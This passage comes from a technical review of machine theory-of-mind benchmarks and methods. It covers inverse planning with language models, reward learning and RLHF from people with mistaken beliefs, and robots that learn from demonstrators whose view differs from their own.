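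Shi and colleagues' own inverse-planning program, LIMP, uses GPT-4o to estimate how likely each action and remark would be if the person had a given belief and intention, then applies Bayes' rule. They think this works because a language model can more easily produce a lie for someone who wants to mislead than recognise one. Misreading the videos explains little of GPT-4o's difficulty, because even when given a correct list of everyone's actions, it answered only 53% of all the questions correctly, compared with 77% for LIMP.

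### Letting a program choose what to model

The designers of BIP-ALM and LIMP decided in advance which mental states to include. AutoToM, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present in *AutoToM*, makes that choice for each question:

1. A language model extracts the situation, actions and remarks at each time step. It then proposes the fewest mental variables that might answer the question, starting with only the last time step.
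2. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and AutoToM discards the unlikely ones. For a belief, the values might be "the roses are fresh" and "the roses are damaged".
3. The language model estimates each probability in the chain from situation to perception, belief and action. AutoToM combines these into a probability for each answer.
4. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM tries adding a variable, such as a goal or a belief, and keeps the one that helps most. If that is not enough, it adds the previous time step and repeats the process.

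To decide when to stop, it calculates a score:

score = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The number α sets a small penalty for each variable, which makes AutoToM more likely to choose simple models.

In one story, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. Kavya starts arranging them for a customer. AutoToM's first model included only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believed, and it gave each answer a probability of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.04, the score was −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM added her action and her goal. These help because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would probably not use roses that she knew were damaged. With the same penalty, AutoToM would have stopped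 without adding them if either answer had reached a probability of about 0.64.

This stopping rule measures confidence rather than accuracy. Suppose a program starts with only Mark's goal and action, and assumes he knows where everything is. It would assign a probability close to 1 to his wanting the water glass, so it would stop without adding his beliefs. The question about Mark mentions his belief, which should lead the program to include it, but records of real behaviour rarely mention what people believe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM can overlook a relevant variable. On MMToM-QA it scored 75.5%, compared with 79.8% when people specified the variables.

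Another way to improve inverse planning is to get better probabilities from the language model. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small model on household activity and used it to correct a much larger one. If fine-tuning doubled the probability that the small model gave to an action, they doubled the large model's probability too, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This method scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 models in the same planner improved only from 65% to 69% as they grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

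### A separate record for each person

An inverse planner can still make wrong inferences if it uses events that the person missed. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) describes PIP-ToM, which keeps a separate record for each person of what they saw, heard or did, and where each piece of information came from. When Jessica tells Kevin that the magazine is in the cabinet, his record shows that she said so, but not that the magazine is there.

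PIP-ToM then identifies whether each possible answer makes a claim about, for example, a belief or a goal, and which evidence is relevant to that claim. It multiplies the underlying inverse planner's estimates by a factor above 1 if the evidence supports the claim and below 1 if the evidence contradicts it. For example, if the person opened a cabinet and found it empty, that is evidence that they don't think the object is there, but the estimate doesn't change if they never opened it. Liao and colleagues describe these factors as heuristic adjustments, so the results are not necessarily accurate probabilities.

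To find out which parts mattered, they removed one at a time. All the scores in the table are for GPT-4o.

| Question | Full PIP-ToM | Without separate records | Without matching evidence to claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA: belief | 99.7% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| MMToM-QA: goal | 90.3% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| MuMA-ToM: belief | 96.7% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| MuMA-ToM: helping or hindering | 84.3% | 84.7% | 67.7% |
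| MuMA-ToM: belief about another's goal | 96.7% | 87.7% | 86.3% |

Removing the separate records hardly changed scores on the belief questions but lowered scores on MMToM-QA's goal questions by 14 points. One likely reason is that the action often reveals the belief. If someone who wants wine is about to open the fridge, they probably think there is wine in it, and a model can work this out without knowing what they have seen. To infer the goal, however, the model has to know which objects the person has already seen and passed over.

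Liao and colleagues examined 121 questions that only the version with separate records answered correctly. In 22, the other version's answer matched a fact the person did not know. In another 37, it explained what the person or others did using events the person did not know about. So information a person lacks can distort an inference even when the answer does not simply repeat that information.

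A more controlled test used 50 stories in which an object moves to one of two places and a character either sees or misses the move. When the character missed it, PIP-ToM answered 99% of the belief questions correctly with its separate records, but only 22% without them. All 78 mistakes made without the separate records named the object's real location. The test did not ask about goals, and the event records PIP-ToM received included information about who could see or hear what. The test therefore shows that using this information helps, but not that PIP-ToM can infer it from video.

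The researchers also tried choosing answers only by matching them to the evidence in a person's record, without inverse planning. This method was correct on every belief question where it could be used. On questions about what one person thought another wanted, it scored 76%, compared with 96.7% for the full program. Knowing what someone saw may therefore be enough to infer what they believe, but inferring what they think others want takes further reasoning.

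### Predicting a destination without modelling beliefs

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (November 2026) found much less benefit from modelling beliefs. In its simulation, pedestrians walk between 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. A pedestrian who stops visiting a café because they think it is closed behaves much like one who no longer likes it.

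The program estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten of their trips. It estimates their beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones, since a pedestrian who has not visited a favourite place lately may think it is closed. It then predicts the current destination from the preferences, the beliefs and the path so far. Halfway along the path, its predictions were right 36% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing.

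Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of these predictions by less than one percentage point, while removing the preference component lowered it substantially. The preference component does not use the belief estimates. A simple inverse planner without beliefs used only how often the pedestrian had visited each place and how directly the path led there. Once it had seen the whole path, it was right 93% of the time. The learned program was right 56% of the time.

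Beliefs probably mattered so little here because pedestrians walk almost directly to their destination. An observer who can see their path does not need to know which other places they think are closed to tell where they are going. Mark's cabinet is different because it is only a place to look for what he wants. The program also estimated beliefs poorly, scoring 33% out of a perfect 100% on a measure that combines missed false beliefs and false alarms.

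The belief component is still useful for asking what would happen if a pedestrian's beliefs changed. When the researchers marked the destination as closed in the pedestrian's estimated beliefs, the program reliably lowered the destination's probability but did not consistently raise the probability of similar places. To train the program, the researchers also needed each pedestrian's true beliefs and preferences, which are available from a simulator but not from records of real people's movements.

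### Whether inverse planning still does better than direct answers

The table compares programs that use inverse planning with general models that answer directly. The later studies gave GPT-4o a written account of each scene instead of the video, so their scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

| Date | Test | Answering directly | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | MMToM-QA | GPT-4V, 44.0% | BIP-ALM, 76.7% |
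| August 2024 | MuMA-ToM | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56.4% | LIMP, 76.6% |
| February 2025 | MMToM-QA | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 50.8% | AutoToM, 75.5% |
| February 2025 | MuMA-ToM | GPT-4o, 63.6% | AutoToM, 81.4% |
| October 2026 | MMToM-QA | GPT-5.4, 73.8% | PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4, 95.5% |
| October 2026 | MuMA-ToM | GPT-5.4, 85.4% | PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4, 94.6% |

Inverse planning still did better than models answering directly in October 2026, but by less than in 2024. On MuMA-ToM, GPT-5.4 answering directly did better than AutoToM had with GPT-4o. The conference version of *AutoToM*, also from 2025, reports that the method outperformed large reasoning models, but it does not cover models as recent as GPT-5.4.

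A model can identify people's beliefs almost perfectly and still fail to infer their goals. When GPT-5.4 answered MMToM-QA directly, it got 98% of the belief questions right but only 49.7% of the goal questions, no better than guessing. With PIP-ToM, the same model scored 91.3% on goals, slightly above the 88.5% that people scored.

Some of these failures may come from models misreading one kind of question. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 1.3% on questions like the one about Mary when it answered directly, and 85.3% with PIP-ToM. A quarter of the goal questions are like this, so a model that always misread them could score at most 75% on goals.

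Inverse planning does not help every model. On MuMA-ToM, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48% when it answered directly and 38% with AutoToM, presumably because it supplied AutoToM with poor probability estimates. Much of the benefit may also come from keeping accurate track of what happens in the story. The program PDDL-Mind translates a story into a formal description, checks how each action changes the situation, and can record who saw or heard what. Liao and colleagues report that it scored 88% on both tests with GPT-4o, higher than AutoToM, without using inverse planning.

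OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5.4, including GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra had trouble with beliefs about moved objects in Yin and colleagues' simulated homes, so it is uncertain whether a newer model would infer goals reliably without a program like PIP-ToM.

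## Reward learners tested on people with mistaken beliefs

In the simulated apartments, Mark was wrong about what was in a cabinet. People can also be wrong about how things work, such as how fast a spacecraft falls or what a robot can do. Several researchers have built systems that learn rewards from people with such mistaken beliefs, though most of these systems were tested on simulated people.

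### Players who misjudge a falling spacecraft

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game like the one in Hong and colleagues' experiments. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags, and often crashes. Reddy and colleagues assume that players act sensibly given a mistaken idea of the physics, and they try to infer that idea instead of treating the crashes as random errors.

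Ordinary methods for learning physics from data do not help, because a recording of the game shows what happened after each key press and not what the player expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues therefore begin with tasks where they know the player's goal. They apply the noisy-rational rule to Q(s, a), which is how good action *a* seems to the player in state *s*:

Q(s, a) = the average, over the next states the player expects, of [reward + γ × value of the next state]

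Here γ is the discount factor. The reward is known, so the main unknown is which next states the player expects. A program adjusts its estimate of these expectations until the player's key presses are as probable as possible. It can then use this estimate to work out what the player is trying to do in a new task.

One task is not enough to infer what a player believes the keys do. If the player always wants to reach the same spot, every key press is consistent with a belief that any key leads there. Using several goals prevents this, because one set of beliefs has to explain the player's behaviour in all of them. In principle the method could also work when the goals are unknown, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the player's beliefs too difficult to learn.

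To test whether the method helps with inferring rewards, they simulated a person on a grid whose direction keys were scrambled, so that the "left" key might move the person down. The person pressed the keys that would have been nearly ideal if the labels had been right. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that the person knew what the keys did, failed to learn the reward. The same program learned it accurately from the same behaviour when it used the person's mistaken beliefs instead. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

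Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, each for 45 games with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. According to *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, the program helped each player using beliefs about the game's physics inferred from earlier players' unassisted games. The earlier players' key presses best fit the physics of a slower game with weaker forces, which is consistent with how people played, since they seemed to underestimate gravity.

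The assistant used this model to infer where the player expected each key press to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. It did not need information about where the player wanted to land. With its help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

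The results clearly show that the learned model was useful, but they are weaker evidence that it described the players' beliefs. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help anyone with slow reactions, including a player who understood the physics perfectly. Reddy and colleagues also accept that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Asking players to predict where the spacecraft would be a second after each key press would help to distinguish these explanations. The study also tested whether the method can infer reward functions only on simulated people.

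### Ratings from people who misjudge a robot

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) tried to infer beliefs and rewards together, without any tasks where the goal is known. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it cleans everywhere except the living room. An owner who doesn't know this may give the robot a low rating. A learner that assumes she does know might conclude that she dislikes something about how it cleaned the other rooms.

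In their model, the rater imagines what the robot ought to do, given the rater's own preferences and beliefs about the robot, and compares this with what it did:

expected rating = highest possible rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here *n* is the number of actions the robot took, and each *p* is the probability of one of those actions under the behaviour the rater imagines. If the highest rating is 5 and the robot takes three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating is about 2.2. Gong and Zhang's program, GeReL, searches for the rewards and beliefs that best explain a set of ratings.

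In a simulated test, one corner of a grid was good and another was bad, and the rater believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. GeReL's estimate of the rewards was 12.2 units from the truth. When the researchers made GeReL assume that the rater's beliefs were correct, the error was 26.7, and it learned the opposite of the rater's preferences. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program made the same mistake.

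GeReL may have succeeded at estimating both together because it had much less to learn about the reward. It was given the two corners that might matter and only had to find a weight for each, while the programs in Reddy and colleagues' grid had to learn a separate reward for each of 49 squares.

Gong and Zhang also tested GeReL on people who watched a robot fetch coffee. In the rain, the robot could either get wet or carry an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a different mobile robot, but both saw the same seven demonstrations. The researchers recruited 20 people for each group and kept 12, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

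Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. They thought the umbrella was more likely to make the humanoid spill the coffee (3.58, against 2.92 for the other robot), although the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill it. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From the ratings alone, GeReL inferred both differences correctly. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that people cared *less* about the humanoid getting wet.

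This is one of the few tests that compare an inferred preference with what real people said they wanted. However, it mainly checks which of two small groups cared more, which random guessing would get right half the time. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that here too, different combinations of rewards and beliefs can explain the same behavior, so what GeReL infers depends partly on the prior assumptions they gave it.

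### A grid that seems to wrap around

An RLHF rater's judgment of a short clip may depend on what they expect to happen after it ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate this with a robot on a grid that has to quickly reach treasure to its right. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B two steps right. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, but one who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

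They compare three ways in which a rater might score a clip:

- The partial return is the total reward earned during the clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters use this.
- The cumulative advantage compares each move with the best move available at that point and adds up the differences. The best possible score is zero.
- The bootstrapped return is the reward earned during the clip plus the reward that the rater expects afterwards, given where the clip ends.

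Suppose the grid is a row of eight cells, the robot starts in the second cell from the left, and the treasure is in the eighth. Each step loses the robot 1 point, and reaching the treasure earns it 20. The table gives the scores for a rater who is right about the left edge and one who thinks the grid wraps around.

| Score | Clip A, correct rater | Clip B, correct rater | Clip A, mistaken rater | Clip B, mistaken rater |
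|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 12 | 14 | 18 | 14 |

The partial return favours clip A whatever the rater believes, only because A is shorter. The other two scores both predict that the rater with correct beliefs will choose B and the rater with mistaken beliefs will choose A, but a learner infers different things from these choices depending on which of the two scores it uses.

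A learner that assumes cumulative advantage also assumes that the rater's beliefs are correct. The mistaken rater approves of moving left at the left edge. In the learner's model this move leads nowhere, so the learner infers that the rater attaches a large reward to the move itself. A robot trained on that reward would keep pushing against the wall.

If a learner assumes bootstrapped return, it estimates a reward *r* for each step and a value *V* for the cell where a clip ends. The rater's false belief makes *V* high near the left edge but does not affect *r*. The learner can separate the two because *V* depends only on the last cell. Suppose the robot goes left and comes back in one clip, and goes right and comes back in another. Both clips end in the same cell, so *V* cancels out, and the mistaken rater has no reason to prefer either. The learner can conclude that the left edge is not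 rewarding in itself. It then discards *V* and trains the robot on *r*.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under certain conditions, even if the rater's expectations are wrong:

1. A reward function can express the rater's preferences about how things go in the long run.
2. The rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They use the same idea of how the world works and how the robot will act for every clip, and they believe that the robot's starting point eventually stops mattering.
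3. There are enough comparisons to show which clip the rater prefers in every possible pair.

The theorem also assumes that the rater sees everything that happens in the clip, so it does not cover raters who see only part of the outcome, like those who judged the robot hand.

In a simulated test, a robot moved around a grid of 25 cells, and two raters wanted it to reach the top right corner. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from each rater, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring its typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 15,000 comparisons would take 12 to 21 hours, even though the grid was very small. Learning was faster when both clips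 in a pair ended in the same cell.

The simulated raters judged clips by bootstrapped return, as the learner assumed. Real raters may judge clips differently. The next table shows whether a learner with unlimited comparisons would recover the rater's goal. The results for raters who use cumulative advantage apply to a learner with a correct model of the environment.

| How the rater judges clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
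|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The safest assumption is that raters judge by bootstrapped return, but it still fails if they compare each move with the one they think is best and are wrong about which move is best. Marklund and Van Roy cite evidence from Christiano and colleagues that the rewards learned from people's comparisons include rewards people were anticipating. This suggests that people think about what comes next, but it does not show which of the two scores they use.

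### What raters think a car can do

The two raters in the grid disagreed about the walls, but both expected the robot to make steady progress. Raters can also be wrong about how well an agent will act. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the clip of the cliff road, while someone who doubts its steering may prefer the clip of the longer road, even if both care equally about speed and safety.

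To test whether such beliefs affect real comparisons, they recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same route. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that could go badly wrong if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

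People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The researchers describe the effect as small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

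The analysis used 46 people from each group. Attention checks had excluded 113 of the original participants, and the researchers counted only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The result could also have arisen because watching a crash may make people more safety-conscious in general, whatever they think of this particular car. Telling another group that the crash involved a different car would help to rule this out.

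If beliefs about the car do explain the difference, a learner that ignores them will infer that people who saw the crash care more about safety, when they may only trust the car less. Bootstrapped return could account for part of this belief, because V would reflect what a rater expects the car to do after the clip ends. It would not account for a rater's worry about what might have gone wrong *during* the clip, because for that period it counts only what happened.

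Dandekar and colleagues are less interested in removing these beliefs from the ratings than in making them accurate, because they think a rater should take into account what the agent will be able to do after training. They prove a bound for a simple case in which raters compare single actions and make no random errors:

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the difference between the rater's estimate of an action's value and the estimate that would lead to the best training result. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a δ of 1 could reduce the return by up to 20.

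They also simulated an agent near a cliff, varying how often it moved at random and how often raters believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.9, while raters who thought it did so 30% of the time produced 1.7. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who wrongly thought it never did so produced a higher return than raters who knew the true rate (3.1 against 1.5).

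They advise telling raters about the agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of comparisons. Like the white lines in the robot-hand experiment, this corrects people's mistakes instead of modelling them.

### Learning from examples without a model of belief

A learner might not need to represent beliefs if it has enough examples of people's behaviour paired with what they wanted. Suppose a program sees many women point to a box after missing the swap, and is told each time which food the woman preferred. It could learn that a woman who points to the box that now holds raisins wants chocolate.

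Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested an early version of this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They used 7,000 examples with known rewards to train a neural network to imitate how simulated people turn rewards into plans. They then worked backwards through the network to infer rewards in 1,000 new cases. Some of the simulated people had false beliefs about risk. Overconfident ones, for example, underestimated their chance of slipping and walked close to danger.

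Across twelve kinds of simulated people, acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum reward. Networks trained on the assumption that people plan perfectly earned 67.0%, and those that assumed noisy-rational planning earned 79.7%. But for people who did plan perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learned network. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact calculation averaged only 71.9% across all twelve kinds of people.

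They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards. This worked fairly well if the network started out imitating a perfect planner. Without that starting point, the method got almost no reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

In *Supervised Reward Inference* (SRI), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to go directly from recordings of someone's behaviour to the reward that person would give any state, without using a planner. Each training task includes recordings and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, SRI's inferences lead to the best results anyone could achieve from the behaviour alone. The result holds only if the labelled states cover every situation that might arise and new people behave in the same way as those in the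 training data.

On Shah and colleagues' test, a version of SRI came close to the maximum reward for every kind of simulated person and always did at least as well as the learned planner. Learning from examples was therefore not the main problem in 2019. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that the difficulty came from having to learn a planner and then work backwards through it.

They also tested SRI on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, as someone mistaken about the target's location might. SRI still learned to reach the right place almost perfectly, because the error was always the same. In another, the demonstrator gestured towards where an object should go without picking it up. A robot trained on SRI's inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer. Training on the true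 reward gave 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored zero or below.

SRI needs a lot of labelled data, especially for harder tasks. The table gives scores for cases where the demonstrator circled around a wrong position. Training on the true reward gives 0.96 for reaching and 0.90 for picking up and placing.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking up and placing |
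|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The largest of these training sets has 12.8 million labelled states, which a simulator can produce easily but people would find very hard to label. When the labels missed some situations the robot could reach, SRI sometimes learned a reward that was wrong in those situations, and the robot exploited the error.

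SRI also cannot use information that is missing from its recordings. If half of the women missed the swap and the recordings do not show which ones, SRI can do no better than the earlier observer who did not know what the woman had seen. If the recordings show who was in the room, SRI could learn that this matters without needing a model of perceptual access.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it needs in advance | Where the mistaken belief goes | Test on real people |
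|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | The person's goal in some tasks | A separate model of what the person expects | 12 players, tested on assistance only |
| Gong and Zhang | Which features might matter, and how beliefs affect ratings | A separate model of what the person expects | 24 raters |
| Marklund and Van Roy | That raters score clips by bootstrapped return | The value of the clip's last state | None |
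| Schwarzer and colleagues | True rewards for many similar tasks | The learned link from behaviour to reward | None |

The methods of Reddy and colleagues and of Gong and Zhang need an explicit model of belief, and on their data the same kind of inference failed without one. Bootstrapped return needs only a quantity that absorbs the belief, if raters judge clips in the way it assumes. SRI needs neither, but it depends on labelled cases. So does Reddy and colleagues' method, which must know people's goals in some tasks before it can infer their beliefs. An explicit model of belief may reduce the need for outside information about what people want, but it does not remove it.

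The methods also differ when people learn from experience. Once Lunar Lander players are used to the game's gravity, a developer using Reddy and colleagues' method could update the model of their beliefs and keep what it had inferred about their goals. SRI would need new labelled examples from experienced players, because the same key presses would now mean something different. If SRI had learned only from women who missed the swap, it would infer the wrong food for a woman who saw it. A system that separately estimates what someone believes can also correct that person's belief, for example by telling the vacuum cleaner's owner that the vacuum gets stuck on hardwood.

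## Robots that learn from people with a different view

Even people who understand what their robot can do, unlike the vacuum cleaner's owner, may see a different part of the room than the robot does. Suppose someone shows a robot how to clear a table. If the person reaches for a plate that the robot's camera missed, and the robot learns to grab at an empty spot, it has copied an action wrongly. If the person leaves a cup because a vase hides it, and the robot learns to clear everything except cups, it has inferred the wrong goal, even if it handles the plates well.

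### A second set of beliefs for the teacher

In *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006) describe an early attempt to prevent wrong inferences about goals. They gave Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab, one set of beliefs for itself and another for its teacher.

Both sets work in the same way. The robot groups what its cameras detect into objects and remembers where each one is and what state it is in, such as whether a button is lit. The two sets differ in what goes into them. If O is everything the robot detects at a given moment, the teacher's set receives only

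O′ = {P(o) : o is in O and V(o) = 1}

V(o) is 1 if the teacher can see object o and 0 if not. The robot works this out by projecting a cone from the teacher's position in the direction the teacher is facing. Anything outside the cone, or on the far side of a barrier, gets 0. P converts positions from the robot's viewpoint to the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher sees a lit button, which then moves behind a barrier and turns off. The robot now believes the button is off. It doesn't update the separate set of beliefs it keeps for the teacher, so the button is still on in that set, which is presumably what the teacher believes. If the robot had only marked each object as visible or hidden, it would have lost this record of what the teacher saw earlier.

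The robot learns a task in four steps:

1. It stores a copy of both sets of beliefs before the demonstration.
2. After the demonstration it lists what has changed in each set, which gives it two descriptions of the goal.
3. It scores the possible rules by Bayes' rule. A rule scores higher if it fits more of the demonstrations, and more specific rules start with an advantage.
4. If the two descriptions conflict, it looks for objects that the teacher's version of the goal covers but that are still unfinished. It points to one of them and waits for a yes or no.

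Breazeal and colleagues illustrate this with four buttons, one red, one green and two blue. Barriers hide both blue buttons from the teacher, who wants to teach the robot to turn all the buttons on. After two demonstrations, "turn every button on" is the best rule from the teacher's viewpoint. The robot can see that the blue buttons are still off, so from its own viewpoint the best rule is to turn on only the buttons they can both see. The robot points to a blue button, the teacher takes down the barrier and says yes, and the robot presses the remaining one.

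A robot with only its own view could have copied every press correctly and still learned to leave the blue buttons alone. This robot asked about the blue buttons because it had the second set of beliefs, and the teacher's answer then settled whether to press them. The example is a single scene, so it shows how the method works but not how often it would succeed.

### Comparing the robot with human learners

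In *Perspective Taking* (2006), Berlin, Gray and colleagues gave people similar puzzles. Twenty people watched a teacher sitting opposite them arrange foam blocks, and another 21 saw only pictures of the same arrangements. In one task, the teacher put pegs in every block with a hole except a blue one, which a barrier hid from him. Learners could conclude that the rule was to fill every hole, or every hole except those in blue blocks.

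The table shows how many people followed the rule that made sense from the teacher's position.

| Task | Teacher present | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the holes, with one block hidden from the teacher | 6 of 20 | 1 of 21 |
| Mark blocks, with some "belonging" to the teacher | 16 of 20 | 7 of 21 |
| Copy a row of building-like shapes | 12 of 20 | 0 of 21 |
| Copy the word "LiT" | 14 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

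A simulated Leonardo saw the same demonstrations. It learned the rule in the table for every task when it used the teacher's beliefs, and the alternative rule when it did not. Berlin and colleagues point out that its choice matched the most popular human choice each time.

This is weaker support than it sounds. The researchers had programmed the robot to prefer the teacher's version, so the match depends on what people did, and only the task with the pegs involves a hidden object. In that task, 13 of the 20 people who watched the teacher followed some other rule, and they agreed little on which one. The two groups also gave their answers in different ways, since those with a teacher arranged real blocks and the others chose a picture. Still, 12 of the 21 people who saw only pictures excluded the hidden block from their rule, compared with one of the 20 who watched the teacher.

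### Two people trying to open the same box

A later study comes closer to inferring preferences. In *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009), someone hid cookies in box A and chips in box B while two people watched. One of them left, and the other saw the snacks being swapped. Later, each came back alone and tried to open box A. The person who had missed the swap wanted cookies, and the person who had seen it wanted chips.

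A helper who only assisted with the action would open box A for both of them, which would be right for one person but give the other the wrong snack.

Leonardo handled this by matching the person's reach to an action it could do itself, in this case unlocking a box. It then looked up what that person believed was in the box, took that snack as the goal, and used its own beliefs to find the snack. It could open a nearby box containing the same snack if it had a remote control, or otherwise point to where the snack really was.

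The robot gave the right help in every version of the task. Twenty people did the same tasks with their own supply of snacks to hand over. When their partner had missed the swap, 14 gave the right snack and none gave the wrong one. When their partner had seen it, 13 gave the right snack and four gave the wrong one. Some participants said they found it hard to remember where the snacks were and who believed what.

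But the robot had help from ten motion-capture cameras, which tracked reflective markers on the people and objects to within a millimetre. It did not have to judge anyone's view from an ordinary picture, which is still difficult for vision-language models. Having only two snacks to choose between also made the task easier.

### When the demonstrator sees more than the robot

Many robots now learn by imitation. A person operates the robot, and a neural network learns to predict the person's next movement from the robot's camera images. The network does not infer what the person wants, so it copies actions wrongly when the person's view differs from the cameras' view.

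In November 2026, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team tested this in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, using a block placed outside the robot's initial view. The robot had to pick up the block with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere. The team compared three ways of giving demonstrations and ran 30 trials for each.

| How the operator gave demonstrations | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
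|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Saw only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Saw only the robot's view, and made the robot lean over and look before reaching | 100% | 60% |

Without a search, the recordings pair images showing no block with reaches by either arm. More recordings of this kind would not help, because nothing in the images shows which arm to use. Matching the operator's view to the robot's made almost no difference when the operator still knew something the robot had not seen.

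The third method clearly improved the choice of arm over the second, by 27 to 64 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Its effect on completing the task is less certain, since the difference between its 18 successes in 30 trials and the second method's 12 could be due to chance. If the robot could succeed only with the correct arm, it completed 12 of the 16 trials in which it chose that arm after the second method, and 18 of 30 after the third. So there is no sign that searching made it better at handling the block.

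For tasks like this, *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends that operators work through the robot's camera views and search before acting. Developers who follow this advice don't have to infer what the operator saw, because the recording contains it. These recordings would also help a system that infers goals. From the first set, it might conclude that the operator does not care which arm the robot uses, but from the third it could infer that the operator always chooses the nearer one.

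Operators may also act on an outdated view. If the video lags, they notice too late that the robot has overshot, and have to wait and correct it. To test how much of this a robot learns, the team replaced up to 80% of the demonstrations for another task with ones that contained pauses and detours. The robot copied the movements, keeping about 90% of the extra distance and taking 29% longer, although no operator wanted a detour. A system that inferred goals instead, and assumed that the operator had seen everything live, might conclude that the operator preferred the longer route.

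Deleting every detour from the recordings would also remove the leaning and looking, so the team advises keeping movements that gather information. The experiments used a few tasks and one type of network, and some results come from a single training run.

### A camera that follows the operator's head

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision in Action*, also had operators work from the robot's view. They mounted a phone camera on a third robot arm that serves as a neck. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the scene as recorded by this camera, and the camera follows the operator's head movements. When the operator peers into a bag to find a banana, the robot records the movement and what it revealed.

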